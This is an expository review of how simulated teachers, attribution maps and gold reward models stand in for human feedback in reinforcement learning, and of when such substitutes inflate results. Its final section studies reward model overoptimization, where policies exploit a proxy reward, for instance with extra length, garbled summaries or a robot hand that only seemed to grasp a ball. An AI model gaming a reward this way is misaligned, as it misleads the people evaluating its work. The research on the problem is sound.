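Using simulated teachers instead of people saves money and avoids a problem noted in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021): trials with only a few people can mislead by chance. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people differ in accuracy, delay, bias and availability all at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. Their simulated teacher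 is a simple rule that gives negative feedback when a robot arm moves away from its target, which let them test eleven feedback frequencies and train twenty agents at each. They concluded that no single frequency is best.

### When the teacher is a copy of the learner

The teacher and the learner can be almost identical. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020), a simulated robot arm learns to sort six objects by shape and colour. The artificial teacher is an agent that learned the task earlier with the same network architecture, 64-by-64-pixel camera images, training settings and reward function.

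A trained agent differs from a human teacher in several ways that make the learner's job easier. If the agent and the learner see the same images, and these are too coarse to tell a disk from a cylinder, neither can notice when the learner confuses the two, though a person watching the simulator might. As with a reward oracle, the function behind the feedback also scores the learner. The agent recommends only behaviour that a network of this kind can learn, because it learned the behaviour itself. If the learner followed every suggestion, it would copy the agent's policy, and its success would show only that the policy can be copied.

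The choice of teacher matters even among such copies. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, trained 100 agents to wipe a table while moving a cup out of the way, a task with a short route and a long one. The agent with the highest reward nearly always took the short route and never visited some situations. Another agent had explored both routes about equally and earned much less, but its learners earned more reward and improved faster than the top scorer's learners. A researcher who picks the top scorer as the teacher may therefore underestimate what good teaching can do.

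Adding more simulated teachers doesn't necessarily add variety, as with related LLM judges. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) tests a learner with eight simulated trainers whose comments are correct between 20% and 90% of the time. The learner estimates each trainer's reliability, which is useful because a trainer who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. But all the comments come from one oracle, made with the same algorithm that the learner uses, Q-learning, which estimates how much total reward each action will eventually lead to. The trainers differ only in how often they contradict that oracle, whereas eight people might prefer different ways of playing.

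### Policy shaping with an ideal teacher

The most useful case for comparing artificial and human teachers is *policy shaping*, which treats a teacher's "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Earlier methods usually converted this feedback into extra reward, which can lead an agent to keep repeating a sequence of actions that earns praise without finishing the task.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that each comment is correct with probability C, independently of the others. Suppose an action has received n "right" and m "wrong" comments. The probability of these comments is C^n (1−C)^m if the action is good and (1−C)^n C^m if it is bad. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, and Δ = n − m, the probability that the action is good is

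P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, one "right" raises the probability from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. One "right" and one "wrong" cancel out. When C = 0.5, the comments carry no information and the learner ignores them.

Griffith and colleagues also assumed that the teacher has only one best action in mind for each situation, so praise for one action counts against all the others. With four possible actions and C = 0.8, a single "right" gives the praised action a 57% probability of being best and each of the others 14%. The learner multiplies these probabilities by its own estimates, which come from playing the game for reward, and uses the result to choose its actions.

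Their experiments used small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A person first labelled the best action in every situation, and a program then used these labels to comment. The researchers could set how often it commented and how often it was correct. Its errors were random, as the learner assumed, and in the main comparison the learner knew the true value of C. Griffith and colleagues also changed the game to fit the learner's assumption about the teacher, taking 10 points off the reward for all but one action in situations where several were equally good.

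For a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 situations, they generated the labels automatically with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm that the learner used.

With perfect feedback on every action, policy shaping beat three rival methods. It scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher, and the best rival scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher commented half the time and was correct 80% of the time, policy shaping still did better in Frogger, by 0.22 to 0.09, but worse in Pac-Man, by 0.13 to 0.25. Griffith and colleagues also tried giving the learner a wrong value of C. When the true value was 0.8 and the learner assumed 0.55, it gained almost nothing from the teacher. Assuming 1.0 did no harm in these games, though they warn that it could elsewhere. These tests cover a teacher whose error rate the learner doesn't know, but the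 errors were still random and independent.

### The same method with 26 people

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested the method with 26 volunteers. The volunteers first played Pac-Man, then watched recorded games and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". The researchers also built a simulated teacher, or oracle, from a policy that always won, which they found with Q-learning. The oracle approved of actions that matched this policy, criticised those that didn't, and stayed silent in situations it had not met in training. The volunteers and the oracle judged the same recorded actions, so any difference in the results came from their feedback.

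A new Q-learning agent then used each set of comments while it played 1,000 games. The scores below are averages over those games, so learning faster raises the score.

| Source of comments | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means criticism | 459 | 410 |

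Human comments improved the score by 36 points on the first board and 59 on the second, compared with 18 on each from the oracle, although Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to be worse teachers. The oracle had learned one way of winning and criticised every other way, while people could approve of several. The oracle's feedback was still useful because in many dangerous situations only one action avoids the ghost.

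The simulated result was too low even though the oracle and the learner used the same algorithm. The oracle counted only one action per situation as good, an error this learner didn't share because Cederborg and colleagues used the version of the formula that judges each action separately. The same assumption caused no error in the earlier experiments, because the altered game had only one best action per situation. Similarity between a teacher and a learner is therefore a reason to check a result, but it doesn't show whether the result is too high or too low.

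The gap between people and the oracle is less certain than the paper's narrow confidence intervals suggest. The paper computes those intervals as if its 780 training runs were separate observations, but the runs came from only 26 people, with 30 runs each. It also used only one oracle, and an oracle built from a different winning policy might have done better or worse.

The volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of the actions, so the learner needed a way to interpret silence. Treating silence as approval improved learning, even when the volunteers had been told that silence would mean criticism. This might be because people stay silent when they are satisfied, but it could also be because the recorded play was fairly good. Approving of every recorded action led to better learning than criticising every action, so treating silence as approval could help whatever the volunteers meant by it. In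 Griffith and colleagues' simulation, the program's silences were random and had no meaning to interpret.

### How people praise and criticise

The volunteers judged recordings, so they couldn't adapt their comments to a learner as it improved. Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) built a video game to study how people reward and punish an agent as it learns. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), they report that people rewarded past actions but also gave rewards in anticipation, to steer what the agent would do next. A standard learner credits such a reward to whatever it has just done. Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate channel for guidance, and a second group of users then taught the agent significantly better on several measures. Testing with an oracle that only evaluates past actions would not have shown that this channel was needed.

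Thomaz and Breazeal also found that people tend to praise more than they criticise. In a study by Bignold and colleagues, ten people taught an agent to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and 66% of their comments were positive. That figure alone doesn't prove bias, because an unbiased teacher would give about that much praise to a learner that acted correctly two-thirds of the time.

Their clearer finding is that another ten people, who suggested actions instead of judging them, gave correct advice almost twice as often. Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay explains the difference. A late "accelerate left" is usually still good advice because the best action seldom changes from one step to the next, but a late "wrong" may be applied to a later action that was right. Such errors depend on what the learner does next, so an oracle that flips a fixed share of its answers at random doesn't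 reproduce them. Bignold and colleagues warn that Griffith and colleagues' results may not carry over if real advisers differ from the simulated one in accuracy or engagement.

People's standards also change as the learner improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. The workers saw the dog walk three times and rated each step from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward). The third walk was always the same safe detour, but the first two differed between groups. The table shows the ratings of the first step of the third walk.

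| First two walks | Third walk by comparison | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the green squares | Better | +9.8 |
| Alright: the same detour | No change | −18.3 |
| Good: the shortest safe route | Worse | −10.8 |

People who had seen worse therefore praised the same step that the others criticized. A trained agent that compares each action with its own policy would give the same feedback in all three groups.

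MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback follows the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The second action has an advantage of +5 when the learner always chooses the first, but −5 once the learner always chooses the third. The third action's advantage falls from +10 to 0 as the learner adopts it, which would explain why people gradually stop praising behaviour that the learner has mastered.

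The ratings support the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but the people who saw this dog gave it an average rating of −18.3, clearly below zero. Perhaps they were also comparing its route with the ideal one, or were annoyed that it hadn't improved.

Policy shaping has trouble when a teacher's standards change. Suppose a teacher praises a detour five times while the agent still walks through the green squares, then criticises it five times after the agent has found a better route. The comments cancel, and the learner treats the detour as if it had received no feedback on it. A reviewer whose comments appear on the NeurIPS page for *Policy Shaping* raised this problem before publication, using the example of training a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally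 only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such feedback would still guide exploration, and that the learner's own experience of the task's reward would correct the rest. That answer is reasonable for their games, but it doesn't help when the teacher is the only source of reward.

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, a learner that treats feedback as advantage, and compared it on a real wheeled robot with TAMER, an older method that predicts the teacher's reward for each action. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one case they gave TAMER many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for the same action. The smaller reward lowered TAMER's estimate, and the robot drove off.

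Using a human teacher doesn't guarantee that a test is independent of the learner. In the test of COACH, the teacher was a coauthor who deliberately used the strategies that COACH is designed to exploit.

Some guarantees are mathematical and need no teacher, but they also have limits. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can learn suboptimal behaviour even from feedback that follows the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges for this and two other kinds of feedback, though real teachers may not consistently give any of the three. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) has a language model supply extra reward in a form that provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but bad feedback of this form can still slow learning without limit. The pilot experiment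 ran without the model's feedback, so it is unknown whether that feedback speeds learning.

### A robot study with similar results

Moreira and colleagues' robot study is more favourable to artificial teachers. They compared the artificial teacher with 11 people aged 16 to 24, who saw the simulated robot on a screen and chose its actions from a menu. Over 300 training episodes, the average total reward was 607 with the artificial teacher, 590 with human teachers and 370 with no teacher. The difference between the artificial and human teachers was not statistically significant (t = 0.85, p = 0.40).

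This p-value means that if the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. It doesn't show that they are equally good, which would require choosing in advance a gap small enough to ignore, then collecting enough data to rule out anything larger. Eleven people are too few for this if their results vary much, and they seem to. Moreira and colleagues' separate totals for learners taught by three of the participants range from 561 to 630, a spread about four times the 17-point gap between human and artificial teaching.

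The test also seems to have compared episodes rather than people, since the published p-values fit a comparison of 300 episodes with 300 others. Taken at face value, the test gives a 95% confidence interval from a 23-point lead for human teaching to a 57-point lead for the artificial teacher. The upper end is about a quarter of the artificial teacher's total benefit. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because episodes from the same training run aren't independent, and we can't learn how other people would teach by adding episodes.

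The design also made any difference between the human and artificial teachers unlikely to appear. Each teacher chose only 100 actions, all within the first six episodes, and the learner then continued with the task's reward alone. The participants had also been told how to solve the task. The study shows that brief, mostly good advice can help a great deal, and that people can give it about as usefully as a trained agent in this task. It can't show how well the artificial teacher would stand in for people who teach for longer or have other goals.

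### Matching the learner's model to its teacher

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, studied a learner that makes an explicit assumption about its teacher. At each step, the teacher picks, from a small batch, the example that should help the learner most. An ordinary learner uses only the chosen example, while their *teacher-aware* learner also infers information from the teacher's decision to pass over the others.

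Let g be the gradient of the learner's error on the chosen example, meaning the direction in which a change to the learner would raise that error fastest. Let ḡ be the average gradient over the batch, with more weight on examples that the learner thinks the teacher was likely to choose. The ordinary learner changes its parameters by −ηg, where η sets the size of the step. The teacher-aware learner changes them by

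−ηg − 2βη²(g − ḡ).

The extra term moves the learner further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example from the others. A larger β means more confidence that the teacher chose deliberately, and β = 0 gives the ordinary learner.

With a machine teacher, the teacher-aware learner was much faster on tasks that included classifying images and learning rewards on a grid. In several tests, the teacher and the learner weren't identical because they represented the examples differently, for instance with features from different image networks. But the teacher still chose examples by essentially the rule that the learner assumed, so these tests couldn't show whether people choose examples that way.

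Yuan and colleagues therefore asked 20 university students to teach both learners on five small maps with good, bad and neutral squares. At each step, the students saw ten arrows, each showing which way to move from one square, and picked the most helpful. The teacher-aware learner beat the ordinary one on all three measures (p < 0.01 in paired tests), although it did worse than it had with the machine teacher. When the teacher picked arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more.

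These results fit the formula, because the term g − ḡ is useful only if the teacher's choice contains information, and a random choice turns it into noise. The random teacher is also a good control, because if the extra term helped only by making larger steps, some of the advantage should have remained. In another test, the machine teacher always picked the least helpful example. A learner with a negative β, which models this kind of teacher, still learned steadily, while the ordinary learner barely improved. An accurate model of the teacher therefore matters more than a helpful teacher. For human teachers, a roughly accurate model was enough to preserve the *method ranking*, the order in which the two learners finished, even though the absolute results were worse.

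Unlike the Apple study of synthetic labellers, this experiment tested competing methods with people, so it gives direct evidence that the ranking carried over. But the task made the students more like the assumed teacher. They could see what the learner currently believed about each square and which way it would probably move, and they were asked to give the most helpful arrow. People who can't see what a learner believes would have to guess which example would help, and their choices might match the assumed teacher's less closely.

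## Attribution maps standing in for human explanations

A teacher who only calls an action right or wrong leaves the learner to guess why. Some methods therefore also ask people to mark the parts of an input that matter. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car. Its trainer may not know the best steering angle but can confirm that braking was right and point to the stop sign as the reason.

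A program can produce an *attribution map*, which scores each part of an input by how much it influenced a model's output. On a picture, the map looks much like a person's highlighting of the parts a network ought to use, but it shows the parts that one network does use.

### How a marking changes the learner

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turn a marking into a penalty. Their method uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to each input feature, such as a pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that feature changed slightly. The annotator sets A_nd to 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to example n, and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

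L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

In the first term, which penalises wrong answers, y_nk is 1 for the correct class k and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives that class. The second term penalises sensitivity to features marked irrelevant. The third is a standard penalty on large network weights θ. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant regions because gradients in relevant regions can rightly be small when the network is far from changing its answer.

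They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square identified the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network got 55% of the test pictures right, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought accuracy back to 96%.

Researchers can also use a marking to make new training data. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes *explanatory interactive learning*, in which a network shows a user its prediction and an attribution map, and the user corrects either one. If the map highlights something irrelevant, the program makes copies of the picture with that part randomised and the label unchanged. That part no longer predicts the label in the copies, so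 training on them should make the network rely on it less.

Guan and colleagues' method, EXPAND, does something similar for agents that play games. It makes five copies of each marked frame and blurs everything outside the marked region in each copy. The teacher's "good" or "bad" label also applies to the copies, and a penalty discourages the agent from valuing its actions differently when the background is blurred.

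### When the marking comes from a related network

In the circular version of these methods, an attribution map replaces the person's marking:

1. Researchers train one network on the task, with the same sort of data and architecture as the learner.
2. An attribution tool finds the parts of each picture that most influenced this network.
3. The program submits those parts as the "human" marking and labels everything else irrelevant.
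4. The penalty makes the learner less sensitive to everything else.
5. The researchers test the learner on data with the same quirks, or check how closely its own attribution map matches the marking.

Suppose the first network's score for a digit is 1 × shape + 3 × square, so it relies mostly on the grey square. Ross and colleagues often count a feature as important if its gradient is at least 0.67 times the largest one. The shape's gradient is only 0.33 times the square's, so the program marks the square as relevant and the shape as irrelevant. The penalty then pushes the learner's weight on the shape towards zero. The learner's map matches the "human" one, and the learner does well if the test squares still reveal the digit. But a person would have marked the shape as relevant and the square as irrelevant.

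When no annotations are available, Ross and colleagues use a network's own gradients to find the features it relied on, mark those features as *irrelevant* rather than relevant, and train a second network that has to find another rule. On the digits with grey squares, a single round was enough to recover normal accuracy. An attribution map is therefore not circular in itself. It can help a learner avoid a similar network's mistake if researchers treat the map as a description of what that network relied on, not as a guide to what the learner should use.

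Recent work uses maps in both ways. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) finds regions whose removal pushes a classifier towards a wrong answer, and uses them to create altered images for further training. This method is closer to Ross and colleagues' search for another rule. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a classifier together with a second network that produces the masks, after finding that masks from ready-made image-segmentation models can be imprecise and hurt performance. The learned masks may well improve accuracy, but agreement between two networks trained together is poor evidence that a person would mark the same regions.

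### Which markings the main experiments used

In the best-known experiments, the correct marking mostly came from the locations of the relevant or misleading objects, which were already available to the programs, rather than from people's drawings or attribution maps.

| Experiment | Source of the marking | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, digits | Known positions of the grey squares | Test accuracy from 55% to about 96% |
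| Schramowski and colleagues, clothing pictures | Known positions of similar squares | Test accuracy from 48% to 82–85% |
| Schramowski and colleagues, leaf disease | A biologist's rule that only leaf tissue counts | From 81% to 87%, or from 50% to 82%, depending on how they replaced the test backgrounds |
| Guan and colleagues, five games | Hand-written rules about game objects | About 30–35% fewer training samples on three games |
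| Guan and colleagues, *Enduro* | Three graduate students, helped by an object detector | Faster learning than with "good" and "bad" alone |

These markings don't copy a related network's preferences, so the gains aren't circular in the way described above. But the markings are idealised, because Schramowski and colleagues assume that their simulated annotator never makes a mistake and finds every irrelevant part that the network's map highlights, while a real annotator would first have to notice the misleading square.

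The leaf experiment used more human input. A network that identified diseased sugar beet leaves with 99% accuracy turned out to rely on the nutrient gel under the leaf. A plant biologist judged that the background is always a wrong reason for a diagnosis, and a program applied this rule to every picture. The rule is simple enough for a program to apply reliably, but it doesn't cover which spots on the leaf indicate disease.

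Schramowski and colleagues also surveyed 106 people about trust. The participants watched a simulated learner improve but never corrected its explanations. When those explanations settled on a wrong rule, trust didn't rise significantly, even as the learner's accuracy climbed from 50% to 100%. People evidently care about the reasons behind an answer, but the survey can't show how well a network would learn from their corrections.

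Another of their experiments shows how an ordinary test can favour the wrong teacher. Many pictures of horses in a standard dataset had a source tag in one corner, and the network had learned to use it. Marking the tag as irrelevant stopped this but lowered test accuracy from 78% to 73%, presumably because the tag also appears on horses in the test set. An attribution map from the original network would have marked the tag as relevant, and could have looked like the better explanation on this test.

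In Guan and colleagues' simulated experiments, trained agents supplied the "good" and "bad" labels. This carries the same risk as using other trained teachers, but the main rival methods received the same kind of labels, so the labels alone are unlikely to explain EXPAND's advantage. That advantage did not extend to *Montezuma's Revenge*, where adding markings to the labels did not help.

The human test covered one driving game, with three runs of each method and at most 30 minutes of teaching per run. The students gave an average of 2,026 labels with markings, or 2,405 without them, and EXPAND still learned faster, so the ranking of these two methods held with human teachers. But the detector had already highlighted the cars and lanes, and the students mainly had to deselect irrelevant ones. Their markings started from nearly the same objects as the hand-written rules, so this is a weak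 test of what people would mark unaided. Guan and colleagues also compared EXPAND with two other ways of using markings, but only in simulation.

Feedback about features can also come directly from a reward oracle. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulates a person who describes which kinds of situation and action are good. The program groups similar situation–action pairs into up to 10,000 clusters and gives each cluster its average true reward. This "descriptive" feedback generally produced the best results of the six feedback types tested. A person probably couldn't supply anything so precise, and the ranking could easily change with real people. Metz and colleagues call for human studies to set realistic error levels.

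### Comparing human and machine attention

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) compared the image regions people marked as needed to answer a question with the attention maps of networks that answer the same questions. Online workers saw a blurred picture, a question about it and the answer, and were asked to sharpen only the regions needed to answer. The networks' attention maps show weights inside the network, so they differ slightly from attribution maps that measure influence on its output. The table gives the networks' average rank correlations with the human maps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

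| Map compared with a person's | All pictures | Without centre-focused human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Best question-answering network | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| General model of where people look, given no question | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| A blob in the middle of the picture | 0.46 | – |
| Another person's map | 0.62 | – |

A blob in the middle of the picture resembles human attention more than the best network does, because people often ask about things there. The second column excludes the human maps that correlate positively with such a blob. The network then does better than the general model, so it has learned something about which regions each question concerns, but its correlation with the remaining human maps is still very low, at 0.11.

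Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, made a similar comparison on six Atari games. They blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's internal output changed. Maps from agents trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.92 with each other. Their correlation with human attention rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after it.

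These two figures are the best reason to expect inflated results. If one agent's map replaces a person's marking, another agent of the same type will match it unusually easily, because it would end up with nearly the same map anyway. The map could still speed up learning by showing an untrained agent where a trained agent of the same type ends up. A person would often mark something different, which might help more or less than the map.

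The gap between 0.92 and 0.32 probably overstates the difference, though. For human attention, Guo and colleagues used a network trained to predict where expert players look, and its predictions correlate at only 0.56 with real gaze. People also remember objects without looking at them, and might mark things they hardly glance at. Both this study and the one by Das and colleagues tested older networks, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

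Looking in the right place isn't enough to play well, either. Agents' maps generally became more human-like as their scores improved, but in *Ms. Pac-Man* they were also more human-like than usual just before the agent lost a life. In one example, the agent's map highlights the ghost, as a person's would, but the agent still runs into it.

### Testing whether a map depends on what the network learned

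Some attribution maps reflect very little of what a network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) propose two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its maps with the original network's. If the maps hardly change, they can't be explaining what the network learned.

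Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights the broad regions that support a prediction. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces an output back to the pixels, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without training. Such a map can look convincing because outlines often coincide with the objects people care about. A learner trained on it would learn from outlines and the network's architecture, even if the researchers believed they were simulating human explanations.

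Passing the test is not evidence that a map resembles a human explanation. In the digit example, a gradient map passes because it depends on the learned weights and so correctly shows that the network relies on the grey square. That information would mislead a learner if the map replaced a human marking. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps only with other maps and with edge detectors, not with human markings.

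Later work also casts doubt on the test's results for particular tools. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that uninformative maps can score well. It also found that strong signals from lower layers often survive when the upper layers are randomised, so even a good map may change only partly. The test is useful for finding maps that ignore the network, but less useful for ranking the others.

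### Equal gains from meaningless markings

There is little direct evidence that attribution maps inflate results. The clearest test would be to train the same learner once on people's markings and once on a related network's map, then compare the results on data free of shared quirks. Neither Schramowski and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues did this. The closest experiment uses deliberately bad markings, and it raises a different problem.

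Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied networks that answer questions about pictures. The test was hard because the most common answers to each type of question differed between the training and test data. The basic network scored 40.1%. Training it to rely on the regions people had marked raised this to 48.2%, but the human explanations don't seem to have caused the gain. Reversing the markings, so that the network relied on the regions people had ignored, gave 48.0%, and random markings gave 48.1%. A second method showed the same pattern.

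The extra training apparently helped by making the network forget the usual answers from its training data. A simple penalty with no markings did just as well, at 48.9%. On a version of the dataset where the usual answers stayed the same, the human markings lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

Networks trained on the human markings relied on relevant regions more often than the others did, though still for only 30% of their correct answers with the first method and 20% with the second. Accuracy didn't reveal this difference. An attribution map could therefore produce the same accuracy gain as human markings without resembling them at all, and a researcher who compared only the gains would wrongly conclude that the map was a good substitute.

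## Large reward models standing in for human raters

No formula gives the quality of a chatbot's answer, so chatbot researchers can't use a reward oracle like those in robot simulators. Instead, they can train a large reward model on real human ratings and use it in place of the raters. They treat the scores from this *gold reward model* as the truth for the rest of the experiment. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and a smaller *proxy reward model* learns from the labels. The researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy and use the gold model to check whether the answers improved.

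### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design because measuring overoptimization precisely with people would have taken too many ratings. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions with human feedback. The experiment goes like this:

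1. A policy writes pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts. In most runs it is a GPT-3 language model with 1.2 billion parameters that has already learned from human-written examples.
2. The gold model scores both answers in each pair, and a program marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produces 100,000 labelled pairs, with a tenth set aside for testing.
3. A proxy with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learns to predict the labels.
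4. The researchers optimise the policy against the proxy. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes to earn higher proxy scores.
5. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

To compare light and heavy optimisation, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far the policy had moved. They used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If π₀ is the original policy and π the optimised one, the divergence for a given prompt is

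KL = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum covers every possible answer y. It is 0 when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 10 answers gives a KL of 1.4 and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9.

Let d be the square root of the KL, and set the original policy's average gold score to 0. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R follows

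R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the score climbs at first, and β determines how soon it turns down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

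The gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gold score is 1.25, at d = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. With 60,000 answers per prompt, the gold score drops to 1.16, although the proxy score is still rising.

Independent normal noise in the proxy can't explain this fall. As in the model p = u + c + e, it would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops improving the answers.

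Larger proxies and more labels both raised gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

### What the gold model and its proxies share

The gold model can't be wrong within this experiment, because its scores define what a good answer is. The results carry over to human feedback only if a proxy drifts away from people's judgements about as fast as from the gold model's, and it may drift from people's faster. All the reward models had the GPT-3 architecture and started from related *pretrained* models, which had already learned to predict large amounts of text. A small GPT-3 proxy may therefore score unfamiliar answers much as a large GPT-3 gold model does, while people may judge them differently.

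The labels were also free of noise, whereas human annotators typically agree with each other on only 60–75% of comparisons, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). When Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models, they found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n sampling, even with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, unless they flipped 25% of the labels. Noiseless labels can therefore make a proxy look safer to optimize than it would be with human labels.

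Even a modest difference could matter. Suppose α is 1 for both the gold model and people, but β is 0.25 for people because the proxy's scores diverge faster from human ratings than from the gold model's scores.

| Answers per prompt | Gold score (β = 0.20) | Value to people (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | 0.66 |

The curve for people peaks at about 150 answers, so a researcher who relied on the gold curve would generate 1,400, nearly ten times too many. The loss at 1,400 is small, but between those two points the gold model's score rises while people would see a decline.

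Gao and colleagues warn that their setting might not transfer to the real world, for instance because of "substantial correlation" between reward models. They also describe a limitation that would remain even if the gold model copied human labels perfectly. Labels can differ from what people actually want, as when evaluators approved a robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, but the experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels.

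One of the paper's printed examples suggests that the gold model's preferences differed from people's. The prompt is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? When a small proxy model chose from 10 answers, it picked the correct one, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers it picked a confused sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a wordy sentence about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Most people would presumably not rank the answers this way, though one riddle can't show how the gold model scores answers on average.

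### Human ratings of over-optimised summaries

In an earlier experiment, people did rate the results of heavy optimisation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then used reinforcement learning to produce policies ranging from lightly to very heavily optimised, and asked their labelers to compare each policy's summaries with ones written by the original posters.

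People's preference for the summaries also rose and then fell as optimisation increased, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. The policies reached a KL of 250, whereas the models that Stiennon and colleagues finally adopted had KLs of 14 and 18. The most heavily optimised summaries still gave the gist of the posts, but in strange language such as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

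This experiment is good evidence that overoptimization isn't an artefact of using a gold model. It doesn't show that a gold model puts the peak in the right place, because no gold model scored these summaries and the experiment covered only one task and one reward model. Checking this would require human and simulated labels for the same task. Dubois and colleagues made that comparison in *AlpacaFarm*, using LLM labels as the simulated ones.

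Stiennon and colleagues also compared two reward models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, on pairs of summaries written by the same policy. This comparison offers a way to estimate how closely reward models are correlated.

| Agreement between | Summaries before optimisation | Summaries after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward models | 78.8% | 71.4% |
| Smaller reward model and a labeler | 65.8% | 57.4% |
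| Larger reward model and a labeler | 70.8% | 62.3% |
| Two labelers | 68.6% | 60.4% |

(The summaries before optimisation came from a smaller policy than those after it, so the two columns differ in more than optimisation.)

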